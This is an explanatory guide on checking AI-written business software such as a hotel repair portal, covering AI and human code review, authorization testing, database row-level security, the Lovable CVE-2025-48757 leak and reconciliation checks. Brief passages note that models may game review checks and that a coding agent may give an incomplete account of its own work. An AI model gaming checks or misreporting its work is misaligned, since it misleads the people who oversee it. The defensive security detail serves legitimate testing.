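Anthropic's figure of under 1% and the rejections that Lin and colleagues counted measure different things, which helps explain the large gap between them. Anthropic's figure leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking, whereas Lin and colleagues counted only comments that somebody had answered. The verification step may also reduce the number of wrong comments. Anthropic hasn't published how many faults the system misses.

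OpenAI's equivalent for security starts with a threat model, which describes what the application does, what it trusts and where it is exposed. People can correct this model. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* explains that the agent can then test a suspected fault against a running copy of the application. In 30 days it scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI says that false alarms fell by more than half during the trial but doesn't say from what level. The tool's forerunner found 92% of the faults in a set of OpenAI's own test projects, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. Some of those faults had been planted, which may have inflated the result, as planted errors did for the spreadsheet tools.

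Anthropic's security product scans a whole codebase, not just each change. The *Claude Security* page says that every finding is checked again before it reaches the customer, and that people review and approve the suggested fixes. The product is in public beta for Enterprise customers, so the assistant would need her employer to arrange access.

None of these companies has published a detection rate for applications like the portal. Their figures are good evidence that professional engineers find the tools useful, but they give a builder little reason to rely on a report that lists no problems.

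### Why the AI that wrote the code is a weak judge of it

An AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the AI that wrote the code. If an agent writes code on the assumption that every logged-in user is a member of staff, the code will show all requests to everyone who logs in, and a review by the same agent in the same conversation will start from the same assumption. When Deng and colleagues also asked the agent to review its own changes, the old fault returned almost as often as before.

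Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models write vulnerable code. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to look for security vulnerabilities in their own faulty programs, the models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. So a specific question in a separate request can bring out knowledge that a model didn't use while writing. But all 89 programs were faulty, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, and the experiment didn't measure false alarms on sound code. Memory errors can also be seen in the code, whereas a wrong belief about who logs in can't.

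Even the companies that sell coding agents don't rely on one agent's account of its work. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI reviews all of its internal code changes with AI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer and the writer are part of the same Codex model. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviews too much and that models may learn to game the checks. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI writes, "We cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct", and treats the review as one protection among several. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for vibe coding depend on a model's judgment.

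A more independent review of the portal needs a new session, without the conversation in which the agent justified its choices. It should also use a model from a different maker, although such models share some weaknesses. The reviewer also needs the portal's written list of rules as its own source for what is correct. Without that list, a different model has no more information about which customers may see which requests than the agent that wrote the code had.

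A second check is most independent when it uses a different method from the first. For example, an agent can log in as one customer and request another customer's record, which tests the software without relying on anyone's reading of the code. A person who knows the customers can judge the result.

### What a second check adds

The audited applications that had any vulnerabilities had a median of six. Suppose that the portal has six and that it goes through a check that finds 60% of them, followed by another that finds 50%. The first leaves 2.4 on average. What happens next depends on *c*, the share of these remaining faults that the second check finds:

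faults left = 6 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − *c*)

If the two checks miss faults independently, the second finds half of the faults that the first missed, so *c* is 50% and 1.2 faults remain. With the same two detection rates, *c* is zero and 2.4 faults remain if the second finds only faults that the first has already found.

If both checks miss the same kind of fault, the result is close to the worse case. Suppose two of the six faults are permission rules that were left out, and neither check can find them. The first check must then find 90% of the other four faults to reach 60% overall, and the second must find 75% of them to reach 50%.

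| How the misses relate | Faults left after both checks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2 |
| Two faults that neither check can find | 2.1 |
| The second finds only what the first found | 2.4 |

If the checks miss faults independently, a third check that finds 50% of faults would cut the number missed from 1.2 to 0.6. But if neither of the first two checks can find two of the faults, a third scanner with the same blind spot would cut the number missed only from 2.1 to about 2.03. A test with two customers' logins that found half of the missing permission rules would cut it to 1.1. An employer that already has one good scanner should therefore spend its next hour on a different kind of check.

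The average number of missed faults can also obscure the chance that at least one remains. Even if the two checks miss faults independently, each fault has a 20% chance of escaping both, so the chance of catching all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%.

Studies have found both very high and very low overlap between scanners. *SecDrift* (2026) reports that the scanner Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs and another scanner, Semgrep, flagged 363. Bandit had also flagged all 363, so adding Semgrep would not have flagged any more programs.

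AI models' findings overlapped much less in a study by the security company Echo. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects, using the same procedure. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible faults remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

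The formula for estimating unregistered applications from two overlapping lists also applies here. If the models found about equally many faults, each found about 48, and any two had about eight in common. The estimated total is 48 × 48 ÷ 8, or about 290, so the three models together would have missed more than half. This is consistent with their misses being largely independent and suggests that running a second model is worthwhile. But some of the 100 may be false alarms that survived the filtering, which would make the overlap look too small and the total too large. The estimate also leaves out faults that no model can find.

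### What a builder should do with the report

The assistant can't judge whether a finding is real. If she dismisses the findings she doesn't understand, she will miss real faults. If she tells the agent to fix everything, it will also change code that was fine, and repairs were a common source of new vulnerabilities in the audit. Aurigemma and Panko mention a similar effect in writing, where students with a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers because they followed its bad advice.

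She can instead sort the findings by what each would let someone do. Most then need a decision that she can make herself or pass to someone else.

| Finding | What the builder does |
|---|---|
| A key or password is exposed | Cancels it with the supplier, creates a new one and stores it on the server |
| A package has a known hole | Has the agent install the corrected version, then tries the portal's main functions |
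| Somebody could see or change data they shouldn't | Asks for a demonstration with invented customers on a test copy |
| Any other finding rated critical or high | Holds the release and sends it to a professional |
| A finding rated low | Records it for the next review |

The person overseeing the software should replace a key reported as exposed even if she suspects a false alarm, because replacing it takes minutes. Deleting it from the page doesn't help if somebody has already copied it.

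She can judge a technical finding by having it demonstrated. She can ask a reviewer in a new session to explain who could do what, to whose data and by which steps, and then to carry out those steps on the test copy. If one invented customer's request appears on another's screen, the fault is real. After the repair, she asks for the same steps again and checks that customers can still open their own requests. If the demonstration fails, the finding may still be right, because the agent may have tried the wrong route. She can then give the finding to a model from another maker, without mentioning the first result, and send it to a professional if that doesn't settle it.

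Her questions should be neutral, unlike "Is this really a problem?" Someone other than the builder should decide whether to dismiss a finding, and a professional should see the whole report on a tier 3 application like the portal. Any repair should be followed by another full scan.

When a tool reports no problems, the approver should find out which files it read, whether it had a login and whether it received the list of rules. She can also test the reviewer, as Pereira and colleagues recommend. An engineer copies the portal, removes the check that a request belongs to the customer's company, and has the reviewer examine the copy. If the reviewer doesn't report the missing check, its empty report on the real portal is no evidence that the permission rules are there. If it does, the approver knows only that it can find one fairly obvious gap, and the faults that an agent leaves by accident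 may be harder to spot.

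## Having people read the code

Scanners and AI reviewers miss faults that depend on what an application is for, and a professional has to judge some of their findings. A programmer who knows what the portal should do can catch more by reading its code. The best-documented method is the program inspection procedure that Michael Fagan of IBM published in 1976. According to Aurigemma and Panko, nearly all later inspection methods follow it.

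### A formal inspection, step by step

A team of at least three people inspects about 100 statements at a time.

1. Somebody who knows the program explains its purpose. For the portal this is the assistant, who also hands out her written list of rules.
2. Each reader goes through the code alone for up to two hours and notes anything that looks wrong.
3. The readers meet for up to two hours. A moderator collects their findings in one list, and they leave the repairs for later.
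4. The author corrects the faults. The portal's author is a coding agent, which should repair one fault at a time.
5. The moderator checks every correction and calls another inspection if much of the code has changed.

The last step matters more than usual here, because repairs were a common source of new vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

Review sessions have time limits because readers find fewer errors in longer sessions. Reading speed also matters, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the common advice to read no more than 200 lines an hour. For unfamiliar code, a cautious plan is about 100 lines an hour, in sessions of about an hour.

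### How much readers find

One person reading a piece of code finds 20% to 40% of its errors according to Panko, and 40% to 60% according to Aurigemma and Panko. The two papers draw on overlapping research, so the lower range is safer to plan with. A round of team inspection usually finds 60% to 80%. Combining separate readers' findings could explain most of that gain. If three people each find 40% of the errors and miss them independently, together they find 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

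In 1999, Panko had sixty students look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average and groups found 83%. The meetings only pooled what the members had already found, so an employer short of time could skip the meeting and have one person merge the lists. If the students' misses had been unrelated, three of them would have found 95% of the errors between them, so they must often have missed the same ones. An employer should therefore choose readers with different backgrounds.

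Average detection rates hide the errors that almost nobody finds. In Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, only 2% of the users noticed a fault in date handling, and 6% noticed a faulty lookup formula. More than 40% missed even the easiest error, and no one found every error. Readers also miss most omissions. Nothing in the portal's code refers to former employees, so a reader is unlikely to notice that a rule about them is missing unless the list mentions one.

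### Whether programmers notice security holes

Most companies now rely on ordinary code review instead of formal inspection. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reviewers notice vulnerabilities this way. In the study, 146 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. One version let an attacker inject a command into the database, and the other accepted a negative quantity, which an employee could exploit. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what it was.

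| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Injection is a standard textbook example, and reviewers recognised it. To notice the negative quantity, they had to imagine what a dishonest user might do. Eight reviewers mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. A missing permission rule is probably more like the negative quantity than like injection, though neither this experiment nor its successor tested one.

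In a follow-up study, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) varied the instructions given to reviewers. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and hashed them with an outdated method.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Noticed the password in the log | Noticed the outdated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
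| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to consider security made a large difference, as it did with the freelancers who stored passwords. Instructed reviewers had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability, which the paper reports as being eight times as likely to find one. The share who noticed the outdated hash roughly tripled. The checklists added no significant improvement, even though the shorter one covered only matters relevant to the code.

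One participant who had not been asked to check security missed the outdated hash and explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A programmer who is only asked to "look over" the portal may assume the same thing. The approver should ask in writing for a security review, and expect the programmer to miss about half of such faults even then.

Both experiments recruited volunteers online, who read unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, so colleagues who know the system may do better. In the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience did not significantly predict success. People who often reviewed code, or who habitually thought about vulnerabilities while programming, were more successful, so those habits are a better basis than seniority for choosing a reader.

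### Reading what an AI wrote

AI has made the amount of code that needs review grow faster than the number of people who can review it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 Microsoft developers and surveyed 2,590 of the company's code reviewers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Respondents compared their work with how it was before AI-assisted programming.

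| Experience in code review | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

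Descriptions of code changes have improved, presumably because AI writes them, but authors understand their own changes less well. One interviewee said a typical answer to his questions was "AI just did this and I left it like that." These authors were employed as engineers. The assistant can't explain any of the portal's code, so a reader has to work out the reasons for it without help.

Most respondents said AI tools had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because people with heavy workloads turn to AI, not because AI creates the difficulty. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to answer.

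Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that coding agents proposed to public projects on GitHub and found that 61% got no review. That figure overstates how careless people are with AI code, because many of the projects rarely review anything. In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written changes and 35% of the human-written ones got no review.

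Among the reviewed changes in those projects, people alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. Many others had both human and AI reviewers, and counting these, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of all changes, whether AI or a person wrote them. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% on human-written changes. A record that a person took part in a review is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the code.

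Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' changes by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes halved. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

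The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They recommend rotating reviewers and re-examining long runs of approvals by one person. Both precautions take little enough effort to adopt without waiting for proof.

### Whether knowing that AI wrote it makes people careful

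Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

Experiments show much less difference in reviewers' behaviour. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A label saying the author had used AI did not change their ratings. A label naming a senior author raised their ratings of identical code, including its security. Some engineers may not have noticed the AI label, and almost all used AI themselves,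 so the result may not hold where AI is less familiar. An approver can avoid the seniority bias by leaving job titles out of what the reader receives.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements gave no sign that they read it more thoroughly. Code's complexity may matter more than its label. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, while labels had no clear effect.

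People can also distrust AI code for no good reason. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two repairs for a vulnerability. AI had written both, but the researchers then told the participants that a person had written one of them. Some switched to that repair, but most ignored the information.

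*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time, because AI reviewers miss fewer and fewer faults while human review takes as long as ever. The argument is strongest for routine changes in a large engineering company with good automatic tests. It is weak for the portal because the worst faults there break rules that only the firm knows, and because even the best AI reviewers tested by Pereira and colleagues missed about two-thirds of defects.

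### What a full reading costs

The median application in the collection by Deng and colleagues has 8,254 lines and took a little over eight days to build. At 100 lines an hour, one person needs about 83 hours to read it once, and three people who each read it need about 250 hours in total. At four hours of careful reading a day, one person would need about 21 working days, and the builder would probably keep changing the code during that time.

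Reading at 200 lines an hour would halve the time. A complete Fagan inspection would take far longer, because it adds meetings. If 83 sessions each used the full two hours of preparation and two hours of meeting, three people would spend a combined total of almost 1,000 hours. Larger applications would take proportionally longer, and a tenth of those in the collection have over 20,000 lines.

Few employers would pay this much to have a repair portal's code read, and they would get little for the money. If the portal has six vulnerabilities, the median in the faulty applications, and one reader finds 30% of them, he would find about two in 83 hours. He would also find ordinary defects, but the assistant and her customers can find many of those by using the portal.

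### Which parts to read instead

Broken access control, injection and login failures made up 60% of the vulnerabilities in the audit, so reviewers can concentrate on the code where these faults do the most damage.

| Part | What to check in the portal |
|---|---|
| Login | Every way of logging in verifies the password or uses the platform's own login |
| Permissions | Each function that returns or changes a request first checks which company the customer belongs to |
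| Payments | The server works out the price itself and rejects negative quantities |
| File handling | Only the right customer can open a photograph, and the portal refuses dangerous file types |
| Secrets | No key appears in the pages, the settings files or the project's history |
| Database rules | The rule for each table names the customer's own company, not just any logged-in user |

Suppose these parts come to 1,200 lines, which one person can read in 12 hours. If the parts contain 60% of the six vulnerabilities and the reader finds 30% of those, that is about one. Someone who read everything would find about two but take seven times as long. Spending another 12 hours on having a second person read the same 1,200 lines makes more sense than starting on the other 7,000.

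A review of only the server's code would miss many vulnerabilities. In the audit, 53% were in the server, 36% in the front end and 11% in configuration files. Login failures were split almost evenly between the front end and the server. Configuration files contained 28 of the 52 critical cryptographic failures, and these files are often short enough to read in full.

To find the relevant code, the reader can ask the coding agent to list every address at which the server accepts requests and the rule that applies to each. Starting from these addresses shows him what a visitor can reach, which he mostly wouldn't learn by reading the files in order. He should then search the code himself for addresses missing from the list, since an agent that failed to protect an old function may also omit it from the list. He should also search for words such as "TODO", "temporary" and "demo", which sometimes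 mark unfinished protection.

The reader could also sample the rest at random, but a clean sample is weak evidence that the rest has no faults. If 300 random lines contain no fault, the rule of thumb used for the audit's miss rate allows up to 3 ÷ 300, or one faulty line in a hundred. The remaining 7,000 lines could therefore still contain about 70 faults, even if the reader missed nothing in his sample.

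### Estimating what two readers missed

Two people who read the same code separately can estimate how many faults both of them missed. The formula is the one for estimating unregistered applications from two lists. Suppose the first reader finds eight faults, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reader found four of the first reader's eight, or half. If he also found half of all the faults, his six imply a total of 12:

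8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together they know of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 faults, so about two remain.

This requires the readers to work on the same version of the code and not compare notes until they have finished. Their findings must be real faults, somebody must recognise when two descriptions refer to the same fault, and every fault must be about equally easy to find. The last assumption is usually false, as Anderson's results show. Both readers tend to find the easy faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out faults involving a permission rule that neither reader knows about.

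Small numbers make it very uncertain as well.

| Faults on both lists | Estimated total | Known | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

One fewer match raises the estimate of remaining faults from two to five. An approver should treat the estimate as a warning and act when the overlap is small. If only two of the faults match, she should hold the release and bring in a third reader or have the agent rebuild that part. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few faults remain, because two readers with the same training may find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

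A second method, which Aurigemma and Panko trace to Mills in 1972, is to plant faults and see how many a reader finds. If the reader finds six of ten planted faults and nine real ones, the real total is probably about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15. This has worked for faults that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones, since people tend to plant simple faults. The method also requires keeping the copy of the portal with planted faults from going live.

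### What the builder can contribute, and when to hire a specialist

The assistant knows things the readers can't learn from the code. She can tell them who the customers are and who at each company may see prices, and decide whether something that surprises them is wrong. She can also leave the portal unchanged while they read it, and keep the list of findings up to date. Her own questions are useful too, such as what happens when a customer sells one of his hotels.

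The non-expert who built the software can't judge whether the code enforces her rules or whether a repair is correct. If she passes the code reader's questions to the coding agent and copies back the answers, the reader gets only the agent's account of its own work and should check it against the code.

The US Army Corps of Engineers also combines the two kinds of knowledge. After opponents in legal disputes found errors in its planning models, it began requiring a team of subject experts and software or spreadsheet professionals to inspect each new model. According to Aurigemma and Panko, an inspection takes a few hundred hours. Inspecting the portal takes far less time but requires the same mix of people.

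An ordinary programmer from the firm's IT department is good enough to review the repair dashboard. An application in the top tier needs someone who does security reviews regularly, and the employer should hire a reviewer from outside if it has nobody. When Braz and colleagues prepared their 2022 experiment, two security engineers each found both vulnerabilities in the code. Only 3% of the uninstructed reviewers found one of the vulnerabilities, and 21% found the other. Two engineers are a tiny sample, and they knew the review was about security, but the gap is very large.

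An outside specialist is also worth the money when the builder has replaced the platform's login with a home-made one, when two readers disagree about whether a serious finding is real, or when their lists of findings barely overlap. The employer should give the specialist the code, the list of rules and a test copy with invented customers, but preferably hold back the reports from earlier checks until the specialist has made a list of findings. The employer can then compare the two sets of findings to estimate how many problems remain undetected.

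The contract should name the parts of the code to read and require a second review after the repairs. Otherwise the specialist may deliver a report and leave the assistant to ask the agent for repairs that no one who understands the code will check.

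## Testing the running application

Reading the portal's permission code takes a specialist, but a non-specialist can do most of the work of checking whether the running portal enforces the rules. The sales assistant can write the tests and run them on a test copy filled with invented customers. Someone else should then repeat them, because an application in the upper two tiers needs a tester other than its builder.

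### A table of who may do what

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends an authorization matrix, a spreadsheet that sets an application's features against its users' roles. Some matrices also record whose data is involved. The portal's matrix has to include this, because hotel employees may read their own hotel's repair requests but not another hotel's. The assistant can fill in the matrix from the rules she wrote for the AI.

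| Action | Signed-out visitor | Hotel employee, own hotel | Hotel employee, another hotel | Repair staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a repair request | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open its photographs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submit a request for the hotel | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change or cancel a request | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| See the hotel's contact details | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| See the price of a repair | No | Manager only | No | Yes |
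| Mark a repair as finished | No | No | No | Yes |

The application should refuse 16 requests in total from an ordinary hotel employee and a signed-out visitor. A reviewer can test all 16 with one signed-out session and two ordinary accounts, one at each of two invented hotels, the North and the South.

1. In one browser, the tester logs in as the North's employee and submits a request containing an unusual phrase and a photograph. She copies the web addresses of both.
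2. In a different browser, she logs in as the South's employee. The North's request must not appear in the list. She then pastes in the two addresses.
3. In a private window without a login, she tries the same addresses and the address of the list.
4. She attempts the forbidden changes, such as cancelling the North's request from the South's account.
5. She returns to the North's account and checks that the request is unchanged and still opens.

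An error message, an empty page or a login form counts as a refusal. If the unusual phrase or the photograph appears in the wrong window, the portal has a serious fault, which she can see without technical knowledge.

The last step also catches a portal that refuses everybody, which would pass every other step. In 2026, a researcher found an application with its login check reversed. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, it gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users, exposing 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. The test in a private window would have revealed this in minutes.

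### Why hiding a button is not a refusal

The fourth step is harder than the others because the portal doesn't offer the South's employee a button for cancelling the North's request. The missing button is weak evidence that the server would refuse the cancellation. Clicking a button makes the browser send a message to the server, and other programs can send the same message. If the server cancels the request without checking who sent the message, hiding the button only makes the fault harder to notice. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* accepts checks in the browser as a convenience for users but says they must never determine who gets access.

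The assistant can open a new session and ask a coding agent to send the test copy's server the message that the button would send. The agent should first send it from an account that is allowed to cancel the request, and she should check on the screen that the request was cancelled. Otherwise, she could mistake a failure caused by a badly written message for a refusal. The agent then uses the South's account to send the message for a second request, and she logs in as the North to check whether that request is still open, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's report.

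Hidden information needs the same treatment. The server may send the price of a repair to every hotel employee, even if the page doesn't display it. To test this, she asks the agent for the server's complete reply to an ordinary employee and searches it for the price.

Long, random request numbers make the web address of another hotel's request hard to guess, but OWASP still advises checking permission for each record, since people can forward a link or leave it in a shared browser.

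A test like this catches nearly every fault in the combinations it covers, but it misses faults in any function left out of the table. Somebody should therefore compare the table with the list of addresses at which the server accepts requests and add a row for anything missing, such as a forgotten function that exports all customer records.

### How row-level security decides

If the browser queries the database directly, the database's own rules have to refuse unauthorized requests. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that a grant lets a type of visitor perform an operation on a table, and a row-level security policy then decides which records the operation applies to.

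Supabase puts every visitor without a login in one role and every logged-in visitor in another. The North's and the South's employees therefore have the same role and the same grants, and only a policy can keep them from seeing each other's records. A policy works like a condition that the database adds to every query. If the condition is that the record's company must match the visitor's, a query from the portal for all repair requests returns only those of the visitor's company. If the condition is "true", everyone in the role gets every record.

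Reading, adding, changing and deleting each need their own policy. When a user changes a record, the database can check both the existing version and the proposed one, which stops an employee from moving her request into another hotel's list.

Even a correct policy leaves some gaps:

- Policies cover whole records. If the price is in the same record as the repair request, an employee who may read the request can also read the price. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, recommends putting sensitive and ordinary information in separate tables.
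- A view, which is a saved query that other programs can use like a table, ignores the policies of the tables behind it unless its author sets it to obey them.
- A policy may rely on details stored in the visitor's login token. If the firm removes someone from a hotel's account, her old token can keep working until the system renews it.

To check for the last gap, the tester can remove the North's employee from the hotel while she is still logged in, then reload the page. If the request still opens, the approver should find out how long she keeps access.

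A request refused for a missing grant causes an error, but one refused by a policy that filters out the record returns an empty result. An empty result could also mean that the test asked for a record that never existed. Supabase therefore advises following every refused change with a check that the owner's record is intact, as in the fifth step of the portal test. Supabase's sample file for a single table contains 14 automatic tests. A coding agent can write similar tests from the assistant's table, and a professional should confirm that they match the table.

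### The Lovable flaw of 2025

CVE-2025-48757, the vulnerability record for sites made with Lovable, covers missing or inadequate policies of this kind. Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival platform Replit, found the flaw on 20 March 2025 while examining Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer (2025) says in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he retrieved the whole table of users, with about 500 e-mail addresses, by changing a query from the site's own page. The page contained a public database key, but no policy limited what someone with that key could read.

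The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script on 1,645 sites from Lovable's public showcase. It opened each home page, recorded which databases the page contacted and requested the full contents of the table from each one. They found 303 inadequately protected database addresses on 170 sites, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

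The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it missed any leak behind a login. It also couldn't reliably identify which tables their owners meant to be public, so a few of the 303 may have been harmless. Palmer's employer stood to gain from the story, but an unconnected engineer reported similar results on 14 April. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he took 47 minutes to collect personal debts, home addresses and keys from several showcase sites.

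Palmer says Lovable at first denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and temporarily took Linkable down. Lovable acknowledged his e-mail of 21 March but didn't respond to its substance. On 24 April it released a security scan that checked only whether a table had any policy, not whether the policy was correct. Palmer published the flaw on 29 May.

In April, Lovable told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human review for sensitive data. After publication, it said that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) marks the record as disputed because the company holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application. That position is hard to reconcile with the April promise, which users without training had good reason to believe.

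Lovable has since improved the scan. The company now says that its automatic check flags rules that give everyone access, and that its advanced checks compare the ownership rules in the server's code with those in the database.

Clicking around a vulnerable site would not have exposed the flaw, because the tester had to request more data from the database than the page did. The portal's table has a "No" for signed-out visitors reading repair requests. To check that entry, a coding agent can request those records directly from the test copy's database without signing in. Some database suppliers also let an owner run queries from their dashboard as if she were a particular user.

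Linkable also shows why the signed-out session needs its own test. When Palmer returned in May, the policies appeared to work for logged-in users. But when signed out, he could still read everything, and he could add a record marked as paid without paying. A test that used only two logged-in accounts would have missed both problems.

### Knowing the right answer in advance

Testers can get the correct answer for every permission test from the table of roles. For calculations, they need another source of correct answers, called an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is known as the oracle problem. Firms often want software for a complicated forecast because nobody knows the right answer, so there may be nothing to check the result against.

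For most business applications, the builder is better placed than an engineer to test the running program. The assistant who built it knows what a normal oven repair costs, which customers have a discount, and that the repair engineers write their time in hours and minutes. A programmer reading the code could see that the multiplication is correct without learning that the times are entered in a different format from the one the code expects.

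A colleague who tests the application should write down the answer she expects before she looks at the one it gives, since people accept wrong values much more readily than they reject right ones. Ko and colleagues conclude that software should give more weight to a user's judgment that a value is wrong than to her judgment that it is right. An approver can do the same by holding a release over one figure that a knowledgeable colleague doubts, even if ten others looked fine to her.

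When she doesn't know the correct answer, she may still know how two answers should relate, and can check that instead. For example, doubling the working time should double the labour charge, and entering the same repairs in a different order should not change the total. Testers call this metamorphic testing.

### Reconciliation checks

Reviewers can check software by reconciliation, as accountants have long checked figures. They compare two records of the same thing and explain every difference.

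| What to compare | What it could catch in the portal |
|---|---|
| Row counts: requests submitted against requests listed | Requests that disappear because the customer's name has an apostrophe |
| Totals: October's invoices against the finance system | Invoices left out or counted twice |
| Signs: credits against charges | A refund added to the bill |
| Dates: visits near midnight or the end of a month | A repair billed in the wrong month, or a day and month swapped |
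| Units: hours or minutes, euros or cents, with or without tax | Amounts that are wrong by a constant factor |
| Single records: an engineer's worksheet against the invoice | The right amount on the wrong customer's bill |

Several of the failures collected by Thorne and Collins could have been found this way. In a well-known 2010 paper on public debt and growth, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used an averaging formula that left out five countries. Comparing the number of countries in the data with the number in the average would have revealed the omission.

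Counts and totals can agree while individual records are wrong. In 2023 Virginia's alcohol authority ran a lottery with more than 40,000 entries after sorting only part of the data. Sorting part of a table doesn't change the number of rows or the column totals. In 2003 a cut-and-paste mistake at the energy company TransAlta matched its bids for power contracts to the wrong contracts and cost $24 million. To catch mistakes like these, someone has to follow a few records from start to finish.

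The comparison also needs a source that doesn't depend on the portal. If the repair dashboard reads the portal's database, the two totals will match even when both are wrong.

### An invoice that looks right

Suppose the portal also prepares invoices, and an engineer spent 2 hours 30 minutes at the North replacing a thermostat. He wrote "2.30" on his worksheet, as everyone in the repair department does. The portal reads this as 2.3 hours.

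| Line | Portal | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Call-out | €60.00 | €60.00 |
| Labour at €80 an hour | €184.00 | €200.00 |
| Thermostat | €140.00 | €140.00 |
| Credit for a returned door seal | −€30.00 | −€30.00 |
| Subtotal | €354.00 | €370.00 |
| Tax at 20% | €70.80 | €74.00 |
| **Total** | **€424.80** | **€444.00** |

The €424.80 total looks normal. All four lines are there, the credit has the right sign, the tax is 20% of the subtotal, and the lines add up to the total. But the portal calculated that total from the wrong labour charge, so checking the invoice's figures against each other can't reveal the error.

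A comparison with the worksheet can catch the error if somebody converts the time by hand (150 minutes ÷ 60 × €80 = €200). The doubling test also works, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The portal charges €400 for a visit of "5.00" hours, which is more than twice the €184 it charges for 150 minutes.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the method. A tester who tried only visits of one, two and three hours would have found every invoice correct. But the firm loses €8 before tax when a visit runs a quarter of an hour past a whole hour, €16 when it runs half an hour past and €24 when it runs three-quarters past. If these visits and whole-hour visits are all equally likely, the average loss is €12 per visit, or €12,000 over 1,000 visits. Customers are unlikely to complain about the error because it lowers their bills.

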